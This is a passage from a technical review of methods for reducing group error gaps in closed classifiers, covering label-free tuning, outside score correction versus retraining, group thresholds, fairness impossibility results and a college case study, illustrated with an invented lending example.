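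In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the labels are missing at this stage as well. They also proposed a method, MARLA, which weights held-out examples much as automatic feature reweighting does and finds the few directions in feature space along which the heavily weighted examples vary most. It then adds to the network's output a correction that can use only those directions.

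Two of their datasets contain hospital records. GRACE covers heart patients, grouped by age and sex, and MIMIC-IV covers intensive-care patients, grouped by race and gender. The table shows worst-group accuracy when the researchers chose settings using no group labels, labels for one of the two attributes, or labels for all the groups. Just Train Twice, an older method, trains a second whole network with extra weight on the examples the first one misclassified.

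| | GRACE: none | GRACE: one | GRACE: all | MIMIC-IV: none | MIMIC-IV: one | MIMIC-IV: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.3% | 91.1–93.3% | 93.3% | 72.1% | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| Just Train Twice | 67.2% | 86.4–90.2% | 90.2% | 72.1% | 72.0–72.2% | 71.9% |
| Automatic feature reweighting | 52.7% | 84.0–87.6% | 87.6% | 74.2% | 73.0–75.3% | 75.3% |
| SELF | 46.7% | 69.2–70.8% | – | 36.4% | 54.7–62.5% | – |
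| MARLA | 94.2% | 92.6–95.0% | 95.0% | 78.2% | 78.5–79.1% | 79.0% |

On GRACE, automatic feature reweighting lost 35 points when its settings were chosen without group labels, and the worst group fared far worse than with no correction. Overall accuracy was 58.5%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary training, so the method was not just trading one group's accuracy for another's. One reason may be that medical outcomes, like loan repayments, depend partly on luck.

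SELF also did badly on the standard benchmarks. Without group labels, its worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on Waterbirds, 43.6% on CelebA and 20.9% on MultiNLI. LaBonte and colleagues had reported 93.0%, 83.9% and 70.7% with group labels. Differences between the two teams' implementations may explain some of the drop.

Labels for only some groups can mislead. On CivilComments, Gourabathina and colleagues chose settings using labels for one identity at a time, then tested on all identities. Automatic feature reweighting scored about 38%, ten points below ordinary training.

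MARLA was much less sensitive to missing labels. Going from all the labels to none lowered its score by 2.2 points on CelebA, 1.3 on CivilComments and less than one on each of the other five datasets. Limiting the correction to a few directions seems to matter. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the worst group's accuracy was 75.3% with the limit and 56.4% when the researchers refitted the whole final layer. With full labels, other methods sometimes did better. On MultiNLI, for example, automatic feature reweighting reached 73.4% and MARLA reached 69.6%.

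Gourabathina and colleagues chose settings without group labels by using worst-class accuracy, which is accuracy on the class where the model is least accurate. This works well when the worst-served group belongs to that class, as blond men do on CelebA. It could mislead the bank in the invented example, where the model is right about 91% of repayers and 86% of defaulters. The bank would favour settings that catch more defaulters, and these would tend to refuse more people. But the worst-served group is group B's repayers, whom the model already refuses too often.

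*Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2023) proposes an alternative called Antigone. The developer trains several ordinary models and, for each one, splits the validation data into the examples that model classifies correctly and those it gets wrong. These two sets stand in for the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. The developer keeps the split whose two sets differ most on average and uses it to choose settings for the bias correction.

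The split can be useful even though it is inaccurate. Suppose a fraction a of the "advantaged" set belongs to the disadvantaged group, and a fraction b of the "disadvantaged" set belongs to the advantaged one. If these mix-ups are random, the gap measured between the two sets equals (1 − a − b) times the true gap. Every candidate's gap shrinks by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. In one CelebA example, men made up 4% of the blond people the model classified correctly and 65% of those it misclassified, so a is 0.04, b is 0.35, and the factor is 0.61. The mix-ups are not fully random, because an image that is hard for one network is often hard for the next. Veldanda and colleagues do not claim that the theoretical guarantee carries over.

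Automatic feature reweighting lost little worst-group accuracy when it used Antigone's group labels instead of the true ones. It reached 81% instead of 82% on CelebA, and 82% instead of 84% on Waterbirds. Ordinary training reached 41% on CelebA and 64% on Waterbirds. Just Train Twice lost more on CelebA, where it reached at best 68.1% instead of 78.6%.

Among the repayers in the invented example, group B makes up 14% of those the model approves and 52% of those it refuses. The factor is therefore 1 − 0.14 − 0.48, or 0.38, and the true gap of 21 points in approval rates would appear as only 8 points. The "disadvantaged" set contains only 250 repayers, which adds sampling noise of more than 2 points. The bank might be able to recognise a setting that removed most of the gap, but it could not reliably rank settings that differed by a few points.

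## Outside correction and final-layer retraining compared

A vendor can retrain its classifier's final layers, while a client can only adjust the scores it receives. Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches. They trained a network on more than 200,000 CelebA photographs to tell women's faces from men's, and it classified 98.4% of the CelebA test faces correctly. They then corrected it in two ways, using the same audit data. Multiaccuracy Boost adjusted the scores from outside, with ridge regression on autoencoder features as the auditor. The white-box alternative was to retrain the network's last two layers, which worked better than the other kinds of retraining they tried.

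They ran the comparison on LFW+a, which they describe as demographically similar to CelebA, and on PPB, which has roughly equal numbers of men and women and of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people. The audit data had no race or skin-type labels.

### Results on the two collections

The first table leaves out the doubtful overall error rate and corrects the two swapped population shares.

| LFW+a, 6,880 test faces | Share of faces | Original error | Corrected from outside | Last two layers retrained |
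|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 21.0% | 23.1% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| Men | 79.0% | 0.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Black women | 2.1% | 20.4% | 8.2% | 11.6% |
| Black men | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Other women | 18.8% | 23.4% | 11.7% | 11.1% |
| Other men | 76.3% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

| PPB, 415 test faces | Share of faces | Original error | Corrected from outside | Last two layers retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
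| Women | 44.6% | 21.6% | 6.5% | 3.8% |
| Men | 55.4% | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Darker-skinned women | 21.4% | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.2% | 5.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.4% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Everyone | 100% | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |

Both methods cut women's error rate by at least half. The outside correction did better for Black women on LFW+a, and retraining did better for darker-skinned women on PPB. Kim and colleagues conclude that the outside correction performs about as well as white-box alternatives, and sometimes better. They repeat this conclusion in the 2019 version, but there they compare it with retraining only on PPB, where the outside correction did not beat retraining for any group.

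Men's error rate rose under both methods on both collections. On LFW+a, both methods removed about the same number of mistakes on women, but retraining added only about 65 on men, less than half as many as the outside correction added. Some increase is unsurprising because the original network mistook women for men far more often than the reverse. A useful correction therefore mostly pushes scores toward "woman", and some men's scores cross the threshold too. A client could get a similar effect by moving the threshold, but Kim and colleagues do not report how much of the improvement this would have achieved.

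Both methods also learned from gender labels, because the correct answer for each audit photograph was the person's gender. Only labels for race and skin type were missing. On LFW+a, the original network was wrong about 20.4% of Black women and 23.4% of other women, so there was little racial gap among women to correct. Its error rate was twice as high for Black people as for everyone else (10.2% against 5.1%), but that was because women made up about 44% of the Black faces and only 20% of the others.

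PPB is therefore the better test of correcting a gap between groups without labels for those groups. The gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women was 34.6 points for the original network, 11.5 after the outside correction and 5.8 after retraining.

### How many people the differences represent

The percentages for darker-skinned women on PPB are based on about 88 people. The original network misclassified 35 of them, the outside correction 11 and the retrained network 6. The fall from 35 to 11 is too large to be due to chance, with a 95% interval of roughly 15 to 40 percentage points. The difference between 11 and 6 is much less certain, at 5.7 points with an interval from about −3 to +14.

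That interval is calculated as if the two results came from different people, but both methods classified the same faces. A paired test would be more sensitive, but it requires knowing which faces each method got wrong, and the paper gives only totals. In the case most favourable to retraining, its 6 mistakes were all among the other method's 11, so the methods differed on five faces and retraining classified all five correctly. If the methods were equally good, all five differences would favour the same method with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. If the methods had no mistakes in common, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would be 33%. The PPB results therefore do not establish that retraining is better for darker-skinned women.

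The result for Black women on LFW+a is just as uncertain. Of about 147 Black women, the outside correction misclassified 12 and the retrained network 17. The difference is again five people, this time in the other direction, and its interval runs from about −3 to +10 points.

The difference for men on LFW+a is much better supported. Outside correction had an error rate of 3.2% and retraining 1.9%, or roughly 174 and 103 mistakes among the approximately 5,400 men in the test set. The interval for the difference is 0.7 to 1.9 points. Since the two methods were level on women, retraining did better on this collection overall. These intervals reflect only the choice of test faces, so another audit sample or training run could change the results further.

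Some of the gain from both methods may also have little to do with bias. The network's error rate was 1.6% on CelebA and 5.4% on LFW+a, so some of its errors on LFW+a came from the unfamiliar collection of photographs. Kim and colleagues suggest that their method could be a lightweight way to adapt a model to new data.

### Smaller audit sets

In the 2018 paper, Kim and colleagues also varied the size of the audit set. As it shrank, the outside correction performed better relative to retraining, both overall and for the groups with the highest original error rates. With very little data, it could outperform retraining. They show this in a plot that the 2019 version omits.

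A likely reason is that the outside correction has fewer weights to fit. In ordinary linear regression, fitting noise adds about σ²d/n to the mean squared error, where d is the number of weights, n the number of examples and σ² the variance of the noise. If the auditor uses 100 features, the added error is 0.125σ² with 800 faces and 0.5σ² with 200. A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 500 outputs has 500,000 weights, far more than the number of faces, so it can fit almost any pattern in the audit set, including accidental ones, unless a penalty or early stopping prevents it.

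With plenty of data, retraining's flexibility helps because it can learn corrections that no weighted sum of autoencoder features could express. The outside correction makes no change when the auditor finds nothing above the tolerance, which limits the damage a tiny audit set can do.

This is a reason to fit few parameters, which a vendor can also do, for example with deep feature reweighting or MARLA. Retraining two layers may have been a poor choice for the smallest audit sets, even if it was best for the full ones.

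### Features a client can read but not change

Some image services return a list of features for each photograph, and the client trains its own classifier on them. This gives the client more than black-box access, because it can read an internal representation, but it still cannot change the network that produces it. Basu, Mallick and Babu (2024), in *Mitigating Biases in Blackbox Feature Extractors for Image Classification Tasks*, studied this case. Their method works without group labels in training:

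1. The client trains a small network, called an adapter, on the frozen features, with a final classifying layer on top. A very strong penalty on large weights makes this first model rely on the easiest pattern, such as guessing hair colour from gender.
2. The client groups the training examples into clusters according to the biased adapter's features.
3. In each cluster, the client calculates each class's share of the examples and gives the class a margin of one minus that share, plus some random noise.
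4. The client trains a new adapter and classifier, using the margins to make rare combinations count for more.

The classifier scores each class by the angle θ between the example's features and a direction that represents the class. During training, the score is s · cos(θ + m), where m is the margin and s is a scale, often 8. Take a cluster in which 90% of the people are blond, so the margin is 0.1 for "blond" and 0.9 for "not blond". If a person's features are 0.8 radians from both directions, the scores are 8 · cos(0.9) = 5.0 for "blond" and 8 · cos(1.7) = −1.0 for "not blond". The model gives "not blond" a probability of 0.25%. If the person is not blond, the loss is large, and training moves the features strongly toward the "not blond" direction. The client drops the margins after training.

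Basu and colleagues tested the method on features from ResNet-18, a fairly small network pretrained on general photographs, and ran earlier methods on the same frozen features. One of these, Learning from Failure, gives extra weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong. Another, Contrastive Adapter, pulls together the features of examples that belong to the same class but that the original network represents differently.

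| Worst-group accuracy, frozen ResNet-18 | Group labels used in fitting | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 38.9% | 27.2% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 49.8% | 56.3% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 66.1% | 13.3% |
| Contrastive Adapter | No | 67.6% | 78.4% |
| Basu and colleagues | No | 80.3% | 81.6% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Yes | 74.7% | 73.3% |

The adapter method beat deep feature reweighting, which had group labels, but group labels were not the only difference between them. Deep feature reweighting fits one linear layer to a small balanced sample, while the adapter has a hidden layer and learns from the whole training set. On a set of coloured digits where colour matched the digit 90% of the time, however, deep feature reweighting classified about 91.4% of the mismatched digits correctly, compared with about 81.9% for the adapter method.

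The adapter method also needs data the bank doesn't have. Basu and colleagues chose settings by overall accuracy on a validation set with equal numbers from each group. The people in that set don't need individual labels, but whoever assembles it has to know the groups. The method's results were also uneven. On UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, the classifier predicted race, and accuracy was measured for ten groups defined by race and gender. Worst-group accuracy rose from 13.6% to 32.3%, which means the classifier still misclassified about two thirds of the people in its worst group.

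### Later benchmarks

Later benchmarks have done little to settle the comparison between outside correction and retraining. Basu and colleagues did not test Multiaccuracy Boost. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) lists multiaccuracy in a supplementary table beside deep feature reweighting, SELF and class-balanced retraining, but the table compares only what the methods require. The paper's experiments do not include multiaccuracy, so they provide no accuracy figures for it.

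The table lists multiaccuracy as needing group labels for validation but not for training, and as having two settings to choose, the auditor and the tolerance. The algorithm can run without any group labels, but settings chosen without them may not be the best for the worst-served group.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the loss in worst-group accuracy from choosing settings without group labels the "price of unawareness". They divide the highest worst-group accuracy among the tested settings by the worst-group accuracy of the setting with the highest average validation accuracy. If the best setting reaches 80% and the chosen one 60%, the ratio is 1.33. On Waterbirds, they chose settings this way for Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure and MaskTune. Each chosen model was about as biased as one from ordinary training, or more biased.

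Average validation accuracy can be a poor guide to choosing a model or deciding when to stop training. Validation data usually contain the same bias as the training data, so a model that relies on the bias scores well on average. A network may also lose some accuracy on the majority while it unlearns a shortcut, so a developer who stops training when average accuracy dips can stop too early.

A client who corrects scores from outside does not train a large network, so this kind of early stopping matters less. Biased validation data are still a problem. Men are 79% of the faces in LFW+a, so in overall accuracy a one-point rise in men's error rate cancels a fall of almost four points in women's. A client who chooses the tolerance by overall accuracy could reject a setting that greatly reduces women's error rate.

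### What white-box access adds

Basu and colleagues' experiments help separate the benefit of good features from the benefit of knowing the groups. They trained classifiers on two sets of frozen Waterbirds features, one from ResNet-18 and one from ViT-H, a much larger pretrained network. They used either the original training data or a version with equal numbers of examples from each group.

| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | Original training data | Group-balanced training data |
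|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 features | 38.9% | 83.6% |
| ViT-H features | 88.0% | 92.4% |

Better features alone raised worst-group accuracy by 49 points without any information about the groups, and balancing the groups alone raised it by 45 points. Each added much less when the other was already in place.

However, features that suit one task may not suit another. On CelebA, a classifier trained in the ordinary way on ViT-H features had a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. Basu and colleagues' method raised it to 62.9% and Contrastive Adapter to 82.2%. A client without group labels could not have measured worst-group accuracy directly.

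The extractor's training also affects accuracy. When Basu and colleagues pretrained a network to recognise gender and then used its features to predict blond hair, worst-group accuracy was 6.5%. Balancing the groups in the second stage raised it only to 43.3%. All the classifiers in this experiment were weak, with an average accuracy across groups of at most 58%, but the result suggests that balanced data cannot fully make up for features the extractor never learned.

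White-box access lets a vendor change such features, or at least use features that the network learned for the task. With ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, ordinary training of the whole network gives a worst-group accuracy of 62.4%, compared with 38.9% on frozen features. But Basu and colleagues' own method gained only 0.5 points from training the whole network, scoring 80.8% compared with 80.3% when it was frozen. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on PPB, running the outside correction on the classifier's internal features instead of the autoencoder's did not help darker-skinned women. If retraining really was better for them, the ability to read the internal features does not by itself explain why.

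White-box access can provide clues about people's groups, though it does not reveal them. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' method, TAB, records the loss on each training example throughout training and splits each class into two clusters according to these histories. The developer repeats examples from the smaller cluster until the two are equal in size, then retrains the network from scratch. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the smaller clusters contained a much higher share of minority examples than the training data as a whole. A client with only query access cannot obtain these histories. In lending, however, a borrower's bad luck can make an example as hard to learn as one from a minority group.

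Using information from inside the model has so far worked less well than retraining with group labels. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) describes a correction that uses the network's gradients, which measure how its output responds to internal changes, but needs no group labels and does not change the weights. It raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. Deep feature reweighting, which uses group labels and retrains the final layer, reached 92.9% and 88.3%, although the Waterbirds figures come from networks of different sizes. Because the methods differ in both labels and retraining, the gap cannot be attributed to either one alone. However, Hill and colleagues found that retraining helps mainly when the held-out data are better balanced, which suggests that the labels account for much of the gap.

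White-box access might help the bank less than it would help a face-analysis client, because the features in a loan file are mostly numbers and categories that the bank can already read. Access to the vendor's network would help most if the vendor used data the bank lacks, such as a fuller credit history. The bank could then correct the scores using a better description of each borrower, but it still would not know which borrowers belong to group B.

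## What outside correction achieves when group labels are available

If the vendor's model stays closed but the bank knows each borrower's group, the bank can measure the error gap directly and adjust each group's decisions separately. Any remaining shortfall is then due to the closed model or to the problem itself, not to missing labels.

### A separate threshold for each group

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defined two goals for such a correction. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in every group so that, for example, people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one. Equalised odds also requires the same false positive rate. To fit the correction, the client needs a sample with scores, correct answers and group labels.

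In the invented example, the model uses a threshold of 0.5 for both groups and approves 95% of group A's repayers and 74% of group B's. The bank could keep that threshold for group A and lower it for group B. The scores below are also invented.

| Threshold for group B | Repayers approved (of 500) | True positive rate | Defaulters approved (of 300) | False positive rate | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
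| 0.5 | 370 | 74% | 30 | 10% | 160 |
| 0.4 | 440 | 88% | 50 | 16.7% | 110 |
| 0.3 | 475 | 95% | 95 | 31.7% | 120 |

A threshold of 0.3 equalises the true positive rates at 95%. It also cuts the bank's wrong decisions from 400 to 360 without affecting anyone in group A. A threshold of 0.4 would lead to ten fewer wrong decisions than 0.3, but it would not fully equalise the true positive rates. With the 0.3 threshold, the false positive rates are further apart than before, at 31.7% in group B and 15% in group A.

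Equalised odds would cause more wrong decisions. With these thresholds, the way to achieve it with the fewest errors is to raise group A's false positive rate to 31.7%, the same as group B's. The bank would approve about a fifth of the group A applicants it now refuses, chosen at random, and refuse about 1% of those it now approves. Wrong decisions about group A would rise from 240 to about 373, with no benefit to group B. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the lender bears the losses and so has a reason to predict better for the group it serves badly.

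The bank would need to know the group of every new applicant, not just of its past borrowers. A lender that is not allowed to ask about race cannot use the method. Two applicants with a score of 0.4 would also get different answers because of their group. The mortgage lenders suing New Jersey object to this kind of race-conscious choice.

The method also works, less precisely, when the vendor returns only decisions. *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness* (Putzel and Lee, 2022) extended this version to more than two possible answers. The client draws each new answer at random from fitted probabilities, because always choosing the most likely one can restore the original decisions. In tests on synthetic datasets of 1,000 people, 30% of the corrections that minimised total errors stopped predicting at least one answer. Giving more weight to rare combinations of group and answer reduced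 this to 0.2%, but made the predictions somewhat less accurate overall.

### What retraining would add

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether retraining a model works better than only setting its thresholds. They trained 11,000 models on six tabular datasets, many with methods that build fairness into the training data or algorithm. In the main experiments, they took the most accurate of 1,000 models on each dataset, regardless of fairness, and gave each racial group its own threshold. At any given level of equality, this matched or beat the accuracy of all the other models.

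Earlier studies often found that retraining a model worked better than adjusting its thresholds. Cruz and Hardt attribute this partly to comparing methods that started from different models, and partly to requiring exact equality between groups when thresholds were adjusted but not when models were retrained. They corrected for the first problem by re-optimising each retrained model's thresholds for accuracy alone, which showed how good its underlying scores were.

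On tabular data, then, a client with group labels loses little by using a closed model, as long as the vendor's scores are as good as any the client could produce by retraining. Adjusting thresholds can't add information that the scores lack. Cruz and Hardt's main datasets had between 0.6 and 2.3 million people, and they used a fifth of those people to set the thresholds. The bank has 4,000 people in total. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text.

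*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) shows theoretically that, for a wide range of fairness measures, the best trade-offs between fairness and performance come from group-specific thresholds on each person's true probability of success. For some measures, however, the best rule can be an upper limit on that probability, which favours people with a lower chance of success over people with a higher one and would be hard to explain to the strongest applicants.

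### Corrections that need labels only for fitting

A bank might obtain group labels for some past borrowers, for example through a voluntary survey, but not for new applicants. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, designed a correction for this situation. It adds a function of the applicant's features, T(x), to the original model's log-odds. The client chooses T to minimise

average change in the predictions + λ · measured unfairness,

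where λ sets how much fairness counts. Measuring unfairness requires group labels, but measuring the change in predictions requires only people's features and the model's outputs. Once the client has fitted T, it can correct a new applicant's score without knowing the person's group.

Multiaccuracy Boost makes the same kind of adjustment as FRAPPÉ, but it searches for any pattern in the residuals, while FRAPPÉ tries to reduce a measured gap between known groups. A direct comparison would show how much group labels help in fitting, but Ţifrea and colleagues did not make one.

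FRAPPÉ compares correcting a model's outputs with retraining the model. For logistic regression and similar models, it proves that the two objectives differ only by a constant and so have the same solution, provided the correction uses the same features as the original model. In experiments, a simple linear correction to a three-layer network achieved about the same trade-offs between fairness and accuracy as retraining the network. On the Adult income data, producing a full set of trade-offs took 12 minutes with the correction and 85 minutes with retraining.

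FRAPPÉ also compared well with FairProjection, an earlier outside correction that needs each person's group at decision time. It could reduce violations of equalised odds by a further 53% on Adult, 37% on COMPAS (a dataset about reoffending), and 32% and 50% on two education datasets. Prediction error rose by at most 2%.

Outside correction had the largest advantage over retraining when group labels were scarce. In one test on Adult, Ţifrea and colleagues kept group labels for 0.1% of the training data, fewer than 50 people. Retraining then did no better than randomly replacing some of the model's predictions with the favourable answer. FRAPPÉ reduced the gap about as much as retraining did, but lost much less accuracy. Retraining has to learn the task and the fairness correction together, so it can overfit the few labelled people or, if stopped early to prevent this, learn the task badly.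 The test used only one dataset, which was a favourable one because T was strongly related to marital status and family relationship, and these are strong clues to a person's sex.

*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) proposes a simpler correction for models that take the sensitive attribute as an input. The client queries the model twice, once with each value of the attribute, and averages the two scores. On three datasets, this reduced the difference in favourable predictions between groups by up to 38%, with accuracy within half a point of the original. In theory, the method removes the difference completely under certain assumptions. Most of the difference remained in these tests, so much of it must have come through other features. The method would have no effect on a lending model that doesn't take race as an input, because both queries would return the same score.

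Commercial language models pose a similar problem, because a client may see only the probabilities of possible answers. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, turned those probabilities into features for a small classifier. For the Adult data, the steps are:

1. The client asks the language model whether a person earns more than $50,000, and records the probability of each answer.
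2. It asks for the person's sex twice, once supposing a high income and once supposing a low one.
3. It combines the answers into four probabilities, one for each pairing of sex and income, and adjusts them to match the real outcomes and group labels in a training sample.
4. It trains a classifier on the four numbers using a standard fairness algorithm.

For a new person, the client uses the model's prediction of their group. This method still needs real labels for fitting, unlike methods that use predicted labels throughout.

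Xian and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with three open models and one closed model, GPT-4o. With the open models, they could also train classifiers on the internal features, as a client with white-box access would. On Adult, with fewer than 1,000 training examples, the four probabilities gave better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than the thousands of internal features. With much more data, the internal features were better. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with small audit sets.

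Leaving out the guesses about group membership made the results worse in most cases. One exception was COMPAS, where the guesses carried little information. A classifier trained on the language model's answers identified race with a balanced accuracy of only 66%, compared with 50% by chance.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

Some limits remain even with full access and complete labels. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) covers the conflict between calibration within each group and "balance", which requires repayers to have the same average score in every group, and likewise defaulters. Let p be the share of a group that repays (its base rate), s₁ the average score of its repayers and s₀ the average score of its defaulters. If the scores are calibrated, their overall average equals p:

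p = p · s₁ + (1 − p) · s₀, so p/(1 − p) = s₀/(1 − s₁).

If s₁ and s₀ are the same in two groups, p must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect, with s₁ equal to 1 and s₀ equal to 0. In the bank's example, 75% of group A and 62.5% of group B repaid. If repayers average 0.85 in both groups, calibration requires defaulters to average 0.45 in group A and 0.25 in group B.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proves a related result for yes-or-no decisions. In group A, 2,280 of the 2,400 people the bank approves repay, or 95%. Suppose a better model matched that rate in group B by approving 475 of its 500 repayers and only 25 defaulters. Approved borrowers would then be equally likely to repay in both groups, and the true positive rates would also be equal. But the false positive rate would be 8.3% in group B (25 of 300) and 15% in group A. Approving 20 more defaulters in group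 B would equalise the false positive rates, but then only 91% of its approved borrowers would repay. The paper reports the same conflict in COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, whose scores were approximately calibrated for each group but had unequal error rates.

A client can keep calibration and equalise a single combination of the two error rates, but *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) shows that even this is unattractive, because the paper's correction withholds information about randomly chosen people. The bank would give some members of group A the group average of 0.75 instead of their own scores, so its decisions about them would be worse.

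### Six corrections at an Ontario college

The most detailed test of outside correction with group labels concerns students, not borrowers. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, studied a public college in Ontario that uses a vendor's platform to predict which new students will complete their programmes. Advisers contact the students whom the system flags as at risk. The researchers could not run their tests on the college's own system, so they built a similar one from 168,550 student records, 97,599 of them for domestic students and 70,951 for international students. They then treated it as closed and applied six corrections, testing each on 42,138 students whose records they had held back:

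- GetFair moves a single threshold shared by all groups.
- Decoupled Classifiers fits a separate adjustment of the scores for each group.
- Reject Option changes predictions for students with scores between 0.4 and 0.6. It predicts success for the group it treats as disadvantaged and failure for everyone else.
- Modification with Bias Scores (MBS) reverses selected predictions to bring the gap between groups below a target.
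- Bias Mitigation estimates how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and replaces some predictions in the group it treats as disadvantaged.
- Group-Balanced Conformal Prediction (GBCP) sets group thresholds so that about half of each group receives a prediction of success.

A "positive" here is a prediction of success. A false positive is a struggling student who the system predicts will succeed, so no adviser gets in touch. A false negative is a successful student whom the system flags, which uses an adviser's time and may stigmatise the student. The researchers ran each correction separately for residency, gender and age.

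| False positive rate: struggling students missed | Domestic | International | Women | Men | Under 25 | 25–35 | Over 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 43.8% | 56.3% | 56.1% | 40.6% | 43.0% | 62.1% | 66.8% |
| GetFair | 49.9% | 56.4% | 60.9% | 45.0% | 49.0% | 67.3% | 71.0% |
| Decoupled Classifiers | 43.8% | 56.3% | 56.1% | 40.6% | 42.9% | 62.1% | 68.1% |
| Reject Option | 38.4% | 58.2% | 49.6% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 55.9% | 63.0% |
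| MBS | 43.8% | 55.1% | 83.7% | 73.4% | 42.9% | 62.1% | 66.8% |
| Bias Mitigation | 43.8% | 77.3% | 56.1% | 40.6% | 42.9% | 62.1% | 66.8% |
| GBCP | 16.4% | 8.7% | 12.1% | 11.8% | 12.1% | 12.5% | 15.5% |

| False negative rate: successful students flagged | Domestic | International | Women | Men | Under 25 | 25–35 | Over 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.9% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 6.9% | 6.2% | 2.1% | 3.4% |
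| GetFair | 5.2% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Decoupled Classifiers | 7.9% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 6.9% | 6.2% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Reject Option | 11.7% | 1.7% | 5.9% | 10.6% | 10.1% | 3.7% | 5.0% |
| MBS | 7.9% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 6.2% | 2.1% | 3.4% |
| Bias Mitigation | 7.9% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 6.9% | 6.2% | 2.1% | 3.4% |
| GBCP | 37.1% | 50.0% | 40.7% | 36.5% | 36.9% | 42.2% | 43.7% |

Bias Mitigation raised international students' false positive rate from 0.563 to 0.773 and left domestic students' results unchanged. It changed 706 predictions, all for international students and all from failure to success. The published rates imply that roughly four in five of these students did not succeed, and without the correction, advisers would have contacted them.

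The correction widened the gap between international and domestic students because the researchers' version of the method treats the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the system already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. The gap widened in all 20 repeat runs with different random seeds, because the choice of disadvantaged group depends only on group size.

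MBS was the clearest case of what McConvey and colleagues call fairness theatre, in which the official measure improves while the errors people experience stay the same or get worse. It almost closed the gap between successful women and successful men by predicting success for nearly everyone. The share of struggling students it missed rose to 83.7% among women and 73.4% among men.

GBCP missed far fewer struggling students, but only because it flagged about half of all students. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have about 100 flagged students in the first weeks of term. But the researchers set the 50% target and could have chosen a different one. The uncorrected system predicted success for about 82% of students, and using that figure as the target would have equalised the groups' rates without adding to the workload.

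None of the corrections clearly helped the 42 test students whose gender the college recorded as unknown, a category that combines non-binary students with missing data. The uncorrected system correctly predicted success for 12 of the 18 who succeeded. GetFair, Reject Option and GBCP each raised this to 13. MBS raised it to 18 but also wrongly predicted success for two thirds of those who struggled.

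Reject Option used the same rule about group size. McConvey and colleagues ran it again, this time treating the group with the lower rate of predicted success as disadvantaged:

| Reject Option, by residency | Domestic, missed | International, missed | Domestic, wrongly flagged | International, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 43.8% | 56.3% | 7.9% | 1.9% |
| International students treated as disadvantaged | 38.4% | 58.2% | 11.7% | 1.7% |
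| Domestic students treated as disadvantaged | 49.9% | 46.2% | 5.2% | 4.3% |

The last row amounts to using a threshold of 0.4 for domestic students and 0.6 for international students. It comes close to equalised odds, cutting the gap in missed students from 12.5 points to 3.7 and the gap in wrongly flagged students from 6.0 to 0.9. The published rates imply that overall accuracy would fall by less than half a point and the total number of flags would fall slightly. Outside correction can therefore work on this system, although it would miss about 500 more struggling domestic students and about 280 fewer international ones. Bias Mitigation changed no predictions under the new rule.

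Both rules treat a prediction of success as a benefit, which makes sense for a loan but not for a struggling student who needs help. Neither rule establishes who is disadvantaged. As McConvey and colleagues point out, the college would have to decide that with its students and staff.

The study covers one college under simulated constraints. The researchers could not check whether their system's predictions resembled the real system's, and they do not expect the exact error rates to carry over. They also adapted the published methods, sometimes heavily. The original GetFair adjusts a model's training settings, not just its threshold, and the original Bias Mitigation queries the model itself, while the study's version queried a substitute. None of the six methods was Hardt and colleagues'. The poor results are therefore better evidence of how these versions perform, and of how easily a plausible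 default can misdirect a correction, than of the best a college with group labels could do.

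## Why the error gap cannot be measured exactly without group labels

McConvey and colleagues could tell that a correction had backfired only because they knew each student's group. The bank doesn't know its borrowers' race, so the usual workaround is to predict it for each borrower and use the predictions to measure the gap.

A bank needs two datasets to estimate the error gap from surnames and addresses. Its records hold each borrower's surname, address, score and repayment, but not race. A second dataset, usually from the census, gives the racial make-up of each surname and area but contains nothing about loans. Individuals can't be matched across the two datasets, and the second is often just a table of percentages.

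### Predicting race from a surname and an address

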